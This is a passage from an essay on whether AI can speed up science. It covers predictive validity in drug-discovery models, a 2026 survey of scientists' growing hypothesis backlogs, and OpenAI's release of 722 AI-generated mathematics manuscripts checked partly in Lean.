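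Scannell has since applied the argument to AI in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, where he discusses why feeding AI data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. In *The predictive validity crisis* (2025), Scannell and Singh call the collapse of predictive validity in preclinical models the core problem of drug discovery.

Robin's team may have lowered the predictive validity of its test by using bacterial beads instead of the photoreceptor fragments Robin had recommended, and a better list of drugs would not make the test more predictive.

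The argument is strongest against systems that only supply more candidates. A language model that supplies better candidates shifts the whole bell curve upwards, which helps even when the test is poor. Language models can also help to design tests, an approach tried with Robin. The historical part of the case is uncertain. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the average validity of the disease models in use has fallen, because a good model leads to good treatments, after which both the disease and the model lose their commercial and academic interest. They can't easily check this, because a model's validity becomes clear only once drugs have succeeded or failed in patients. Scannell had also earlier listed other causes of rising costs, including cautious regulators and competition from good older drugs.

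### The queue for the laboratory

By 2026, economists had begun to measure whether scientists have more hypotheses than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined records of how people use Google's Gemini with a survey of working scientists. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and that the models' output needed substantial checking. The economists concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

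DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that 41% of the survey's 637 scientists in the United States and Britain had a larger backlog of hypotheses than three years earlier, and 43.5% said their main obstacle had shifted to a later stage of research in the past two years. When asked what limits progress most, the scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection (24% overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering).

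These answers fit the argument that experiments are now the bottleneck, but fewer than half of the scientists reported either change. The survey also included computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom don't do laboratory work. The respondents estimated their own backlogs, and a long list of untested ideas isn't a loss in itself, because most of the ideas may not be worth testing.

DeepTech深科技 gives the example of a research group that used to have ten ideas a month and could test eight. With AI, it has 100 ideas and can test ten. If 10% of the ideas are correct in both cases and the group picks at random, it finds an average of 1 correct idea a month instead of 0.8, and the increase comes entirely from the two extra tests. If the group or a model can rank the 100 ideas well enough that 25% of the top ten are correct, the average rises to 2.5. So the 90 extra ideas help only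 if the group or a model can pick out the better ones, and the evidence on whether models or experts can do this before a test is mixed.

A shortage of tests may also change which ideas scientists pursue. According to DeepTech深科技, nearly half of those surveyed said that AI pushes them towards incremental questions with plenty of data and clear criteria for success. Fewer than three in ten had become more willing to take on risky, unexplored subjects. Under the formula p × V − c, preferring incremental questions is sensible when tests are scarce, but it favours the ideas that least need a language model.

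The survey is consistent with Alexander's claim about Einsteins, since ideas on the level of relativity are still scarce even when 90 ordinary ones are waiting in a queue. But it contradicts his assumption that an Eddington will always be free to test an idea.

Laboratories can also make tests cheaper by automating them. The US National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory intended to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant covered everything, each protein would cost about $67, and each success would cost about $1,340 at a hit rate of 5%. By Scannell and Bosley's reasoning, the price matters less than whether the measured properties predict anything useful outside the laboratory.

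### Mathematics, where failures cost little

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate as soon as a model produces it. In the largest demonstration, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

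The model therefore made progress on 9% of the problems, the same rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the gene screen. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of these 372 that OpenAI counts as fully solved at 63%, which would be about 6% of all the problems the model tried. This hit rate is very poor by the standards of the laboratory studies, yet Leech and colleagues call it "insanely impressive". Mathematicians had failed to solve the problems, in some cases for decades, so the base rate was close to zero. A failed attempt also used computing time rather than laboratory time.

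It didn't take much computing time either. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. The failures also have to be paid for, and if each cost as much as a success, a result would cost 4,000 / 372 = 10.8 times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is similar to the $8,000 for a correct hypothesis at 25%, but it buys progress on a famous problem instead of a drug that works in a dish. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the total cost of finding ten earlier solutions at about $2,000.

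The 9% is the rate at which the model solved problems. A far smaller share of its finished manuscripts were wrong. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. In a laboratory, a hypothesis that fails its test is also a different kind of error from a positive result that later proves false, but the false positive can take years to discover.

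None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers included Lean code. In Ioannidis's formula, Lean brings the false-positive rate α close to zero, so almost every positive result is correct, however low the prior. A model can therefore fail on nine out of ten mathematics problems and still be useful. Repeating a cell experiment, however many times, cannot bring its false-positive rate as close to zero.

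Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. For a paper that proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code covers one of the corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code always states the main theorem, and Xena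 sees no reason to expect that the remaining statements differ from the intended ones.

The same gap separates a drug pair with a positive synergy score from a treatment for breast cancer, but here it is much easier to close. One of the release's most important results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist can confirm within minutes that it matches the paper's claim. Other theorems take longer to check. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October.

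Even in mathematics, then, easy checking has only shifted the backlog to the people who read the results. DeepTech深科技 cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a shortage of proofs could give way to a surplus, with correct proofs piling up faster than anyone can understand them.
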